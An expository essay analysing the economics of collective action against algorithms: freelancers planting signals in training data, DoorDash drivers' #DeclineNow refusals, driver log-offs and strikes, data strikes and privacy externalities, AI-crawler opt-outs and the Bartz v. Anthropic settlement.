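If γ is low enough, the freelancers face an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody joining and everybody joining are both stable, but each freelancer would be $70 better off if everybody joined. In Hardt and colleagues' model, joining is individually rational once the collective has passed its self-sustaining size, so they overgeneralize when they introduce the model with the remark that "participation in a collective is not individually rational".

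### What a sponsor would have to pay

A sponsor could start the collective by paying its first members. Hardt and colleagues draw an upper limit on this investment, B(α_crit), as an area in a diagram, where α_crit is the size at which the collective sustains itself. One way to calculate the limit is to assume that the sponsor compensates each recruit for what she loses by joining at that moment. B(α_crit) is then the area between *c* and (1 – γ)S(α) from a collective size of zero to α_crit.

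In the example with γ = 0.5, the sponsor pays the first 100 recruits about $30 each, the 200th about $5 and the 250th nothing, for a total of about $4,600. Others then have a reason to join without payment, and the collective can grow until each of the 100,000 freelancers is $70 better off. The sponsor may need to spend less, because a recruit who is confident that the collective will grow will accept a smaller payment.

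If γ is 0.8, a sponsor who wants to keep 1,000 members has to pay each of them about $12, and has to keep doing so indefinitely, each time the platform retrains its classifier and members bear the cost again.

When γ is 0.5, an assurance contract could replace the sponsor. Suppose freelancers sign pledges that take effect only if 1,000 people sign. Unlike the resident in Tabarrok's dike example, a freelancer who expects enough signatures without hers should still sign, since she gets $60.10 by signing and $45.05 by staying out. But she may not bother if she expects the pledge to fail.

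### Who benefits from a planted or an erased signal

Hardt and colleagues do not explain what determines γ, but their definitions of planting and erasing suggest that its value differs greatly between the two. That difference matters more to the decision to join than a modest difference in cost.

A planted signal normally benefits only people who use it. If the classifier has learned to associate the dash with web developers, a freelancer without the dash gains nothing, so γ is close to zero. She could still free ride by copying the dash after the firm has trained its classifier, and get the label without having risked anything while the collective was forming. The organisers can prevent this only by keeping the signal secret, which is hard when they have to explain it to several hundred recruits.

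Some planted signals benefit outsiders from the start. Hardt and colleagues mention a collective that imitates the data of a vulnerable group so that the classifier treats the whole group better. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) imagine neighbourhood associations that edit local records to steer a city's classifier towards improvements they want, such as street trees. Residents who edited nothing would also enjoy the shade, so γ is 1 for them even though the association planted a signal.

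When a collective erases a signal, such as video length, from a platform's classifier, the change applies equally to creators who did not take part. Some of them may lose because their videos had the favoured length, but those who gain do so without joining. For them γ is again 1, and joining does not pay at any collective size. Erasing a signal therefore tends to need more people while giving each of them less reason to take part.

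The same problem arises when a collective tries to change the model as a whole, because all users face the new model whether or not they helped bring it about. Hardt and colleagues show that, for a broad class of simpler models, the critical mass for reaching a chosen model is at most *a*/(*a* + *b*). Here *a* is how strongly the unaltered data pull training away from that model, and *b* is how strongly the collective's data can pull it back. If *b* is nine times *a*, 10% of users are enough.

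A planted signal can also lose its value as more people use it. If all 100,000 freelancers carry the label "web developer", clients can no longer use it to choose among them. The signal is then an exclusive good in Olson's sense, and existing members may want to stop recruiting. In the table, growth from 1,000 members to nearly everyone adds only $9.90 to a member's gain, so even a small loss in the label's value would outweigh it. Hardt and colleagues' model leaves out this loss because it measures only how often the classifier assigns the label.

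### Individual effects, differing costs and the firm's response

The joining condition also holds success fixed whether or not the person joins. This makes little difference for the freelancer. If the collective has 200 members, her joining raises success by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 25 cents to her. Joining still leaves her $4.70 worse off when γ is 0.5.

That quarter of a point is worth about $12,500 in total to the other 99,999 freelancers, since even outsiders receive half of the benefit. A newcomer who valued a dollar for another freelancer as much as a tenth of a cent for herself would therefore join. The same freelancer might refuse to be the first member, however much she cared about the others, because one member achieves almost nothing.

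Differences in cost can make a collective much easier to start. Suppose the cost of joining still averages $30 but is spread evenly among users between $0 and $60. As in Granovetter's crowd, the people who are easiest to persuade join first and make joining worthwhile for others. Growth then needs only about 100 members to start, instead of 250, and stops at about 83% of users, because those with costs above $50 never gain by joining.

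The 100 freelancers who mind joining least have an average cost of three cents. A sponsor who could identify them would need to pay only about $3, instead of $4,600. But people have a reason to exaggerate their costs when someone offers to reimburse them.

Hardt and colleagues also assume that the firm trains its classifier on whatever data it receives. A firm that noticed the dashes could delete them, which would reduce success to zero, or suspend the accounts that used them, which would raise *c*. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) argues that a collective needs to assess its likely effect before it acts, because altering data can be risky, and develops ways to do this from data the collective can observe. Such an estimate would also help potential members, who otherwise have to guess whether the collective is near its self-sustaining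 size.

### Rival and allied collectives

Several collectives may try to influence the same classifier. Battiloro and colleagues' 2025 paper extends the planting bound to this case. For an optimal classifier, rivals lower a collective's guaranteed success by up to

O × R/α,

where R is the combined size of the collectives that want a different label, and O is the largest share of any other collective's altered data that contains this collective's signal.

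Suppose a rival collective has 500 of the 100,000 freelancers, and a fifth of them use the same character with a different label. O × R is then 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, which equals the resistance from all the unaltered data. The self-sustaining size doubles, from about 0.25% to 0.5%. If all 500 use the same character, the self-sustaining size rises to about 1.5%. Choosing a signal that others are unlikely to use can therefore help a collective more than adding hundreds of members.

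The 2025 bound barely counts the help a collective gets from allies. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by including how much each other collective helps or hinders. Collectives that plant the same label on the same signal count as one large collective. If they use unrelated signals, each can rely only on its own members. Collectives of equal size that attach different labels to the same signal cancel each other out, and none is guaranteed success.

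For example, four groups of 100 freelancers with four unrelated signals would each achieve almost nothing, and every member would do better by leaving. If the groups agreed on one signal and one label, they would form a collective of 400 with a success of about 0.75, above the 0.6 at which joining is worthwhile. They could therefore start a self-sustaining collective without recruiting anyone new. The groups might still disagree about which label to choose, since a database administrator gains little from being classified as a web developer.

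Battiloro and colleagues calculated the guaranteed success of four collectives that together controlled 40% of 500,000 records and used the same pattern of features. When the four were of similar size and wanted different labels, their average guaranteed success was close to zero.

They also trained classifiers on synthetic data and on US Census data, in 60 combinations of group sizes and goals. With gradient-boosted trees, success was never below the guaranteed level. With logistic regression, a simpler type of classifier, it fell below that level in two cases. But in 17 of the 60 combinations the guarantee was zero or less, so it would have been no use to the members. A collective also needs some information about the others to calculate its guarantee. Without any, it has to assume that all of them are working against it, and it may wrongly conclude that joining is not worthwhile.

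Their framework also covers "unplanting", in which a collective tries to break an existing association between certain features and a label. The collective has to outweigh all the unaltered data that support the association, whereas one that plants a signal can choose a signal that hardly anyone uses. This is a further reason to expect attacking an existing pattern to take more members than creating a new one.

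### Members who make mistakes

Even in a united collective, members can make mistakes when following instructions. *Sync or Sink* treats these members as if they were a second group with its own data. In its résumé experiments, some members used the wrong character and others put the right character in the wrong places. In some cases, enough mistakes reduced the collective's success from nearly 100% to below 60%.

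How much a member's mistake harms the collective depends on the type of mistake. *Sync or Sink* derives a bound in which members who use an unrelated character do not count towards the collective's size. Members who use the right character with the wrong label do more harm, because their data counteract the other members' data, as a rival's would.

Mistakes also reduce the reward for joining. Suppose each freelancer has a 10% chance of using the wrong character and so getting only what an outsider gets. Her expected extra benefit from joining falls by a tenth, so the success needed to make joining worthwhile rises from 0.6 to 0.67. Since the members who make the mistake also contribute nothing to the collective, its self-sustaining size rises from 0.25% to 0.33%. If the chance of a mistake is 40%, success would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a collective of any size. An organiser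 may therefore recruit more people by writing clearer instructions than by advertising more widely.

### Privacy protection

Firms sometimes train models with differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the result. A common version caps the influence of each data point at every step of training and then adds random noise. This also weakens a collective, because its influence is the sum of its members' influence.

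Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, measured the effect of stronger privacy on résumés, two sets of images and a bank's marketing records. In all four datasets, it raised the critical mass a collective needed for nearly complete success. It also made the firm's own model less accurate, so a firm that used it to keep collectives out would lose accuracy. They found no specific evidence that any firm has tried to use privacy this way.

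Privacy can also benefit members. In the paper's simple model, stronger privacy makes it harder to mobilise enough people but reduces the harm members can expect from exposure. The total burden on the collective is lowest at some intermediate level of privacy.

Privacy lowers a collective's success, S(α), at a given size, but it may also lower the cost of joining, *c*. Suppose it triples the number of members needed for any level of success and halves the cost of joining to $15. With γ = 0.5, joining then pays once success exceeds 0.3, but the self-sustaining size rises from 0.25% to about 0.43%, so the collective is harder to start. With γ = 0.8, the success required for joining to pay falls from 1.5, which is impossible, to 0.75, which a collective of about 1.2% can reach.

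How far *c* falls depends on whom members fear. This form of differential privacy limits what someone can learn about a member from the trained model. The platform still holds the original data and can see whose résumé has a dash after every twentieth word. Differential privacy therefore doesn't protect a freelancer who worries that the platform will suspend her account. Its only effect for her is that the collective needs more members.

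## Delivery drivers who decline low-paid orders

Some platforms assign work and set pay by a fixed rule. Workers cannot retrain such a rule by altering their data, but they can affect its outcome in a particular case. Drivers for DoorDash, the largest food delivery company in the United States, believed that whenever one of them declined an order, the app offered it to another driver for about 25 cents more. The driver who declines gives up that order, and usually another driver gets the extra 25 cents.

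### The #DeclineNow campaign

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two DoorDash drivers in Pennsylvania, started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow in October 2019. They urged members to decline every order that paid less than $7, hoping to make that the minimum in practice. According to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), DoorDash's own minimum was then $3, the group had 40,000 members, and Levy declined about 99% of his offers.

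DoorDash partly confirms the drivers' belief about its algorithm. Its *How Is Your Dasher Paid?* explains that base pay is higher for orders that are "less popular with Dashers" (drivers). DoorDash does not say there that pay rises after every refusal, or by how much. Other delivery apps may work similarly. James Farrar, who campaigns for gig workers, reported in 2023 that the British company Deliveroo had raised its offer for one job from £6.04 to £9.20 over 90 minutes of refusals.

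In an informal test by a group of drivers, those who accepted every order grossed $12.41 an hour and those who declined selectively grossed $21.15, according to Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*. The test does not show that refusals led DoorDash to raise its offers, because a selective driver can also earn more by staying free for orders that pay well from the start, even without a campaign. DoorDash (2026) says that drivers who accept more offers typically earn more, but gives no figures.

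### Who gets the order

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign. One order arrives every minute, and the app offers it to a random idle driver at base pay *r*. Participants decline any offer below a threshold τ, and everyone else accepts any offer. After each refusal, the app raises the pay by δ and again picks at random from all the idle drivers, including the one who just declined. Whoever accepts is busy for *b* minutes.

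Sigg and colleagues set τ at $7, *r* at $4 and δ at $0.25, so the number of refusals needed to reach the threshold is

Z = (τ – r)/δ = 12.

A participant gets the order only if the app offers it to participants 13 times in a row, with participants declining the first 12 offers and accepting the last. If participants make up a share *q* of the idle drivers, the probability of this is *q*¹³.

When *q* is 0.5, participants get about one order in 8,000. Non-participants take the rest for an average of about $4.25, because the app usually reaches one of them after very few refusals. When *q* is 0.9, participants get about 25% of orders, and non-participants earn an average of $5.14 on the rest. The amount above $4, 25 cents in the first case and $1.14 in the second, comes entirely from other drivers' refusals.

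The share *q* is usually larger than the collective size α, the share of all drivers who take part. Non-participants accept any order they can get, so they spend more of their time on deliveries, and participants make up most of the idle drivers. Suppose 60 drivers work in an area where 30 could deliver every order, and half of the 60 take part. On average, participants will make up about 85% of the idle drivers and get about 13% of the orders.

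### When there are more drivers than orders

If one order arrives every minute and each takes *b* minutes, *b* drivers can just keep up. Sigg and colleagues therefore measure the degree of oversupply by N/b, where *N* is the number of drivers. They proved four results about drivers' hourly income:

1. If anyone takes part, the average income of all drivers is higher than it would be without the campaign, whatever the degree of oversupply.
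2. If *N* is no greater than *b*, non-participants gain nothing from the campaign.
3. If *N* is no greater than *b*, participants earn (n/b)(τ – r) an hour more than non-participants, where *n* is the number of orders per hour.
4. If *N* is greater than *b*, participants earn more than non-participants as long as

N/b < [1/(1 – α)] × [1 – α(r + R – d)/((1 – α)(τ – d) + α(r – d))].

In the fourth result, a driver's cost per delivery, *d*, must be less than *r*, the extra pay that non-participants receive because of refusals, averaged over all orders.

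The average rises under oversupply because drivers still deliver every order. Their total costs stay the same, and no order pays less than before. This assumes that no customer gives up while the drivers wait for a better offer.

With 60 orders an hour and 30 minutes per delivery, the third result gives participants an advantage of 60/30 × $3 = $6 an hour. When drivers are this scarce, at most one is idle when an order arrives, so the app has nobody else to offer it to. A participant can decline the same order 12 times and then take it for $7, while a non-participant takes it for $4. A single driver could do this alone, so the $6 is not a collective good.

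Refusals benefit other drivers only when some of them are waiting. The table shows drivers' hourly incomes in the model when half of them take part, after costs of $3.60 per delivery.

| Drivers | Degree of oversupply | Participant | Non-participant | Anyone, without the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 | $6.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 40 | 1.3 | $3.57 | $2.78 | $0.60 |
| 60 | 2.0 | $0.88 | $2.35 | $0.40 |
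| 90 | 3.0 | $0.08 | $1.34 | $0.27 |

Among 60 drivers, participants still do better than they would without the campaign, but free riders gain about four times as much. Among 90 drivers, participants lose by taking part, because a driver who will accept any offer is always available. The average income still rises, as the first result requires, but all of the gain goes to non-participants.

The fourth result predicts that participants will do better in the group of 40. *R* is about $0.67 there, so the right-hand side of the condition is 1.44, above the degree of oversupply of 1.33. In the group of 60, the right-hand side is only 1.35, well below the degree of oversupply of 2. Free riders do better in that group, although failing the condition does not prove that they will.

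A larger collective helps participants, but they don't always earn more than free riders. If 40 drivers share the area, participants earn more than non-participants once at least 15 take part. If 60 share it and 54 take part, participants earn $3.07 an hour, while the six free riders earn $3.27. A driver who cares only about her own income would therefore want the campaign to succeed without taking part herself.

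Real oversupply may be worse than this. Sigg and colleagues cite a study of a large Asian city that found between 200 and 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs. Bonuses for new drivers can add to the oversupply. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, told Bloomberg News that DoorDash uses such bonuses to recruit drivers, and that new drivers who do not know about the campaign act "like the scabs".

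### Simulations and assumptions

Sigg and colleagues simulated groups of 30 to 150 drivers and recorded 10,000 minutes of each simulation after it had settled. As oversupply increased, participants' income fell faster than non-participants'. Free riders gained most when the collective was large and there were only slightly too many drivers. For small collectives, slight oversupply raised the average gain, because refusals then also benefited other drivers. The condition in the fourth result came fairly close to the actual boundary in the simulations between gaining and losing by taking part.

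Real apps probably offer an order only to drivers nearby. To check whether this matters, Sigg and colleagues had the app choose from a random sample of the idle drivers. With samples of ten, participants earned slightly more and non-participants slightly less. Smaller samples also reduced the size of the collective needed to make participation profitable.

Small samples help participants because some contain nobody who will accept a low offer. If 26 of 31 idle drivers are participants, a random sample of ten will contain only participants about 12% of the time, and one of them will then get the order for $7. The samples were random rather than based on location, so the test does not cover a neighbourhood where non-participants gather.

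Two of the model's figures are largely guesses. Sigg and colleagues found no documented source for the figure of 60 orders an hour, which determines how many drivers count as too many. If only 30 orders arrived an hour, 15 drivers could deliver them all, and the degree of oversupply with 40 drivers would be 2.7 instead of 1.3. Participants would then probably earn less than free riders instead of more.

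The other guess is the $4 base pay. Sigg and colleagues chose a figure between DoorDash's $2 minimum and the $7 threshold that would cover the $3.60 cost of driving six miles at 60 cents a mile. But they also cite a report by the campaign group Working Washington, which found that nearly a third of orders lost drivers money after basic expenses. A driver has good reason to decline a $3 order that costs $3.60 to deliver, whatever other drivers do.

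The remaining figures have some support. The campaign itself set the $7 threshold, and the 30 minutes per delivery came from Working Washington's data on more than 200 orders. The 25-cent increase came from drivers' posts in online forums, which are weaker evidence. The model also starts every order at the same pay, so it leaves out one of the main reasons to decline an order, the chance that a better one will come along.

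### Working in shifts

Because an oversupply of drivers makes free riding profitable, Sigg and colleagues propose that participants work at different times of day. Each would work as many hours as before, but fewer would compete for orders at any one time. The drawback is that fewer participants would be available to decline low offers.

If 54 of the 60 drivers take part and split into two equal shifts, only 33 drivers work at a time, 27 participants and the six non-participants. In the model, participants' income rises from $3.07 to about $6.05 an hour and non-participants' falls from $3.27 to about $2.14, so taking part now pays better than free riding.

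If only 30 of the 60 take part, two shifts raise participants' income only from $0.88 to $1.03, and non-participants still earn more than twice as much. In the simulations, more shifts also helped large collectives, and the more drivers there were, the larger a collective had to be before extra shifts helped.

Shifts require more coordination than declining orders, which each driver can do on her own. They also create a new temptation, since a member who secretly works both shifts can earn $6 in each extra hour. Demand in the model is the same at every hour, but real drivers would have to agree on who works the dinner rush and who works the quiet afternoon.

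Drivers outside the collective could also work during the hours when its members do not. According to DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating*, every driver on the company's new rating system can go online at any time without reserving a slot. More than 8 million people made deliveries for DoorDash in 2024, so a local collective may find it hard to limit the number of drivers.

### How DoorDash discourages refusals

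The model has no penalty for declining. DoorDash lets drivers decline any order, but it gives better offers to those who accept more. In 2021, drivers had to accept at least 70% of offers to qualify for "Top Dasher" status. A newer scheme combines acceptance with other measures. DoorDash's *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible* describes the pilot version, in which acceptance counted for 25 points out of 100 and the top tier required 75, so a driver with no points for acceptance needed full marks on everything else to reach that tier.

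The current rating also counts a driver's orders over the last 30 days, which further disadvantages drivers who decline often. Drivers in the top tier get priority on all offers and, on average, the shortest waits. This priority contradicts the model's assumption that the app chooses among idle drivers at random.

Even a moderate preference in the app for other drivers would hurt participants badly. Suppose again that 26 of 31 idle drivers are participants, but that the app is only half as likely to pick a given participant as a given non-participant. The chance of picking a participant falls from 84% to 72%. A participant gets the order only if the app picks participants 13 times in a row, and the chance of that falls from about 10% to about 1.5%.

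DoorDash also pauses some drivers for five minutes after they decline too many orders in a row, and may end their session after three pauses, according to *DoorDash can pause or end your Dash for low acceptance rates!*, a blog post by the driver Doug H, updated in June 2026. Drivers see a message that the pause gives other drivers the first chance at the orders. DoorDash had not introduced this policy in every city. Where it applies, a lone driver may be unable to decline the same order 12 times, as she does in the model when drivers are scarce.

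Hidden tips make the $7 rule harder to follow. DoorDash does not show the full amount of a large tip until a driver has accepted the order. KQED's *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike* reports that the company said it does this because drivers would otherwise repeatedly decline orders. A participant who refuses a $6 offer may therefore lose an order that would have paid her $10.

### Switching off the app

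*Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) describes a quicker method used by Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. Several times a night, they switched off their apps together for a minute or two. The apps registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then came back online. They may not have gained overall, since they also lost time and perhaps passengers.

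The temptation to stay online depends on demand. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) analyses a game between two drivers who can each switch off to raise the fare. When demand is low, they face a prisoner's dilemma. As demand rises, the game becomes an assurance game, or "stag hunt", and when demand is high enough, each driver does best by switching off whatever the other does. As in the DoorDash model, free riding becomes less attractive when there are fewer spare drivers.

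Platforms can respond by changing how they set prices. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) cites research in which a minimum price ends the cycle of log-offs and surges, because prices no longer fall low enough to make logging off worthwhile. A minimum price would also give drivers some of what they wanted.

Recent log-offs have mostly been strikes for a higher rate of pay. Any increase also goes to drivers who kept working, so the free-riding share γ is 1, and those drivers can take the orders that strikers leave. Platforms can make working during a strike even more attractive. Before a strike in India on 31 December 2025, Zomato and Swiggy offered drivers up to 150 rupees per order and between 3,000 and 10,000 rupees a day, according to Free Press Journal's *Zomato & Swiggy Boost Incentives To Counter New Year's Eve Gig Workers' Strike* (2025). IANS's *Swiggy, Zomato hike delivery incentives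 amid nationwide gig workers’ strike call* reports that one platform also temporarily stopped penalising drivers for refusing orders, which made it less risky to log on.

Inc42's *Delivery Platforms Log Record Festive Orders Despite Gig Workers’ Strike* estimates that more than 200,000 workers logged off. Yet Zomato and its sister company Blinkit had a record day, with more than 450,000 workers delivering over 7.5 million orders. According to Storyboard18's *If the system was unfair, they wouldn’t show up*, their chief executive, Deepinder Goyal, said they had paid only the usual New Year's Eve incentives. The Quint reports that union leaders disputed this and alleged that the companies used temporary incentives and the police to weaken the strike. Even if the higher estimate of strikers is right, enough people were willing to work on one of the busiest nights of the year.

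Brazilian couriers seem to have gained more from their strike of 31 March and 1 April 2025, which reached 70 cities. They wanted the minimum payment per delivery to rise from 6.50 to 10 reais. Less than a month later, the delivery company iFood announced an increase of 1 real for motorcycle couriers and 0.50 for cyclists, as Brasil de Fato reported. The timing suggests that the strike helped, although iFood might have raised its rates anyway. Couriers who had worked on both days got the same increase as the strikers.

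A short stoppage costs each participant less than an indefinite one. Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026) reports that hundreds of app workers in Mexico stopped work for two hours on 15 May 2026 to demand fair rates and a collective agreement. But a platform can also wait out a two-hour stoppage more easily.

On 9 October 2026, more than 200 drivers for the South African retailer Takealot began an indefinite stoppage in Pretoria West, according to their representatives. They switched off their apps and demanded 50 rand per parcel instead of 27.50. Takealot had rejected similar demands in June, saying that it paid 5–15% more than its competitors and could not sustainably afford more. The drivers interviewed in *Takealot delivery drivers switch off apps in Pretoria* (Thorne, 2026) earned 800 to 1,600 rand a week and spent an average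 of 1,200 on fuel. On those figures, a driver who stopped for a week would lose at most about 400 rand, and in a bad week would save money by staying at home.

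## Withholding data from platforms and AI developers

In what researchers call a data strike, users withhold the data that a platform's algorithm learns from, much as drivers withhold work by switching off their apps. A striker might delete her history, browse privately or stop rating films while still using the service. If enough users do this, the algorithm gets worse, and the firm may offer a concession to get the data back.

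Suppose a streaming service has a million users, a better privacy policy would be worth $50 to each of them, and a striker gives up personal recommendations worth $5 to her. The new policy would protect everyone, so strikers, unlike freelancers who plant a signal in their résumés, cannot keep the benefit to themselves, and the free-riding share γ is 1. Striking is worthwhile for her only if it raises the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points, but one person's ratings barely change a model trained on a million people's. If her strike raises the chance by one in a million, her expected gain is a two-hundredth of a cent, so she has no reason to join unless she cares about the other users or about doing her part.

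### What a strike does to a recommender system

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, made some of the first measurements of how withholding ratings affects a system's recommendations. They used two public collections of film ratings, one with a million ratings from 6,040 users and the other with 20 million from about 138,000. In each simulation they removed the ratings of randomly chosen strikers, retrained the system and counted how many of the films people liked were among those it would have recommended. Strikers still used the service, but it ranked films for them by average rating instead of by their own tastes.

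When no data was withheld, the system trained on the smaller collection found 77.4% of the films people liked. A strike by 30% of users reduced this only to 76.7%, while a boycott, in which the same share left the service, reduced it to 53.9%. But ranking films by average rating alone finds almost as many as the full system does, so even a total loss of personalisation would lower this figure only slightly. Vincent and colleagues therefore also reported the damage as a share of the gain from personalisation.

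| Benefit of personalisation lost when 30% strike | Smaller collection | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

Strikers lose the whole benefit. In the larger collection, more than four fifths of the damage comes from the strikers' own worse recommendations, because the remaining users' ratings contain most of the same patterns. Non-strikers there lose a quarter of the benefit only when 77% of users strike. Large commercial services have far more than 138,000 users, so a strike against one of them would probably hurt the strikers much more than anyone else.

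As a strike grows, users give up slightly less by joining it, because the recommendations they lose have already got worse. If the recommendations were initially worth $5, they are worth about $3.73 after a 30% strike in the smaller collection and $4.79 in the larger one. These drops are too small to make the strike grow on its own.

Vincent and colleagues considered a strike by 30% of users realistic because surveys had found that 28–35% of consumers in Europe and the United States had boycotted or favoured a company for political reasons. Those surveys do not show how many people would join any particular campaign, and the simulations do not model recruitment.

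An organiser could instead recruit people with similar tastes. When half of the women in the smaller collection went on strike, the system found 0.38% fewer of the films that other women liked and 0.09% fewer of the films that everyone else liked. This puts more pressure on one part of the firm's business, but a strike against discrimination would most harm the people it was meant to help.

The simulations also assume that the firm retrains its model without the strikers' data. If the firm doesn't retrain it, the model keeps what it learned from data that users have since deleted. *Data Leverage* (2020) therefore argues that the effect of such strikes depends on how well regulation can force firms to retrain or delete their models.

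Where firms do have to remove data, a group can do more damage by choosing carefully what to withdraw. If two people's records teach a model the same thing, deleting one may not change the model unless the other is deleted too. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) compares a group that knows the whole dataset with individuals who each see only the model and their own record, and proves that the group can do more harm in a simple learning problem. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, choosing records by their estimated value clearly did more damage than choosing them at random. Such coordination makes a small strike stronger, but it gives nobody a selfish reason to join, since people who stay out still benefit from any concession the strike wins.

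### What other people's data reveal

Someone who withholds her data may lose her privacy anyway. If people who resemble her share theirs, a platform can infer much of what it would have learned from her. Economists call this effect of sharing on other people a data externality.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two users whose traits are almost perfectly correlated. The first cares little about privacy and sells her data. The platform now knows nearly everything about the second, so he has little left to protect and will sell for almost nothing, however much he values his privacy. His data in turn reveal her traits, so the platform pays her almost nothing too.

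In their general model, each person's data consist of her trait plus random noise with a variance of 1. Her loss of privacy is proportional to the reduction in the platform's mean squared error when it predicts her trait. The lowest price she will accept is

p = v × (σ² – I)² / (σ² + 1 – I),

where *v* is the value she puts on privacy, σ² is the variance of the trait, and *I* is the reduction in error that other people's data have already achieved.

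Suppose σ² is 1, a perfect prediction would cost each person $100 in lost privacy, and any two people's traits have a correlation of 0.8. The formula then gives these results for one person:

| Other people who have sold | Privacy she has already lost | Lowest price for her own data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $50.00 |
| 1 | $32.00 | $27.52 |
| 2 | $45.71 | $19.10 |
| 10 | $69.57 | $7.10 |
| 100 | $78.82 | $3.70 |

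A user who would have demanded at least $50 for her data if she had been the first to sell will accept $3.70 after 100 similar people have sold theirs. The low price is not evidence that she cares little about privacy. If all 101 people sell at $3.70, each ends up $78.82 worse off than if nobody had sold.

Unlike striking for a concession, refusing to sell can still be individually rational here. If the platform offers everyone $5, a person gains by refusing as long as no more than 22 of the other 100 sell. Once 23 have sold, withholding her data protects less than $5 worth of privacy, so she does better to sell. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, one where everyone refuses and one where everyone sells. Acemoglu and colleagues find the same two outcomes for a pair of users over a range of prices, and assume that the platform gets the one it prefers.

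A platform can also break up a collective refusal by approaching people one at a time. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan analyse such "divide and conquer" offers in *The Economics of Social Data* (2020). Each offer compensates a person for the further privacy she loses by selling, given that everyone before her has already sold. In the example, the first person would get $50, the second $27.52 and the third $19.10. Buying from all 101 people would cost the platform about $560, although together they would lose more than $8,300 worth of privacy.

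Acemoglu and colleagues' main result concerns people who value their privacy more than the platform values knowing about them. If their traits are uncorrelated with anyone else's, the market is efficient, because they keep their data and the others sell. If their traits are correlated with those of people who care less about privacy, and they value their own privacy highly enough, the market is inefficient and can even do more harm than good. With two users and a correlation of 0.8, the platform buys both people's data even if each values privacy at twice what the information is worth to the platform. Competition between platforms does not solve this inefficiency.

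Bergemann and colleagues study a different use of data, in which an intermediary buys information about consumers and sells it to a firm that sets prices. As the number of consumers grows, the payment to each falls towards zero and total payments stay below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to their number. This holds when the data are anonymous. If the data identify people, the firm can charge each a personal price, so each has her own reason to protect her data and the payments stay above zero.

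In their model, the externality can also be positive. Suppose patients all misjudge a treatment in the same way. Their pooled data let each of them correct her own judgement. Someone who withholds her data also benefits, so she free rides on the people who shared. Withholding data can therefore either contribute to a collective good or take advantage of one, depending on what the data are for.

### Opting out and licensing together

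Writers, artists and publishers whose work is online can ask AI developers not to collect it. A website's owner does this by naming the developers' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, in a file called robots.txt. Few have done so. In a sample of Slovak sites, *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found opt-outs on 2.94% of sites on a list drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on 4.78% of the others. Only 47% of the opt-outs came from files individual sites had set up. Another 30% were defaults a vendor had set for its customers.

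An opt-out may also come too late. Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt file as it stands when it copies a page, so its archive keeps older pages from sites that have since opted out. *Apertus* (2025) describes a language model whose developers applied opt-outs retroactively, removing from the older data every site that had blocked at least one of several AI crawlers.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what developers lose by respecting opt-outs. They trained one model on a large collection of educational web text and others on the same collection after removing sites that had opted out by January 2025, which reduced the text by 8%. The model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and training on the reduced collection gave an average of 42.8. Also removing 1,158 news publishers, which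 made up another 4% of the text, gave 42.6. These differences are too small to show that any version was better.

Part of the explanation is that other sites republish the same material. When Fan and colleagues respected the opt-outs, the share of documents containing a long passage that also appeared on the *New York Times* site fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. As with personal data, much of what an owner withholds is still available in other people's copies. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones. The models did worse without content from major biomedical publishers, which is harder to replace. A few such publishers could have more bargaining power than thousands of general news sites.

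Owners who bargain separately can also end up with very little. Suppose two newspapers report the same events, and a developer would pay $100 for the facts from either one. Once the developer has a licence from one paper, it gains nothing by buying from the other, so each paper has a reason to undercut its rival. A collective licensing body, which sells permission to use many owners' works and divides the fees, could charge up to $100 and give each paper half.

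Because the body pays only its members, owners have a reason to join. But a third newspaper with the same facts could stay out and sell them for $10, leaving the body with no buyer. Like a cartel, the body needs nearly every owner of similar material to take part. A body for novelists or medical publishers could tolerate more outsiders. Some countries reduce the problem with extended collective licensing, which lets a representative body also license the works of non-members who haven't opted out.

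### Class actions and membership by default

American class actions also make membership the default. A few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and the result binds anyone who does not opt out by a deadline. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the AI developer Anthropic over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. A judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026.

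The settlement covers 482,460 works and comes to about $3,100 per work before costs. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the lawyers charged between $550 and $2,250 an hour, so $3,100 would pay for less than six hours even at the lowest rate. Few authors could have gained by suing alone for that amount, although some may have hoped for more, since the law allows up to $150,000 per work.

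Suing as a class solves the problem of sharing the cost, because no owner can collect a payment without contributing. The court awarded or set aside about $122 million for lawyers, expenses and administration, or roughly $254 per work, and this money comes out of the fund before the owners receive anything. Each owner therefore pays in proportion to what she receives, which Olson thought members of a voluntary group would have to do to reach the best level of a collective good.

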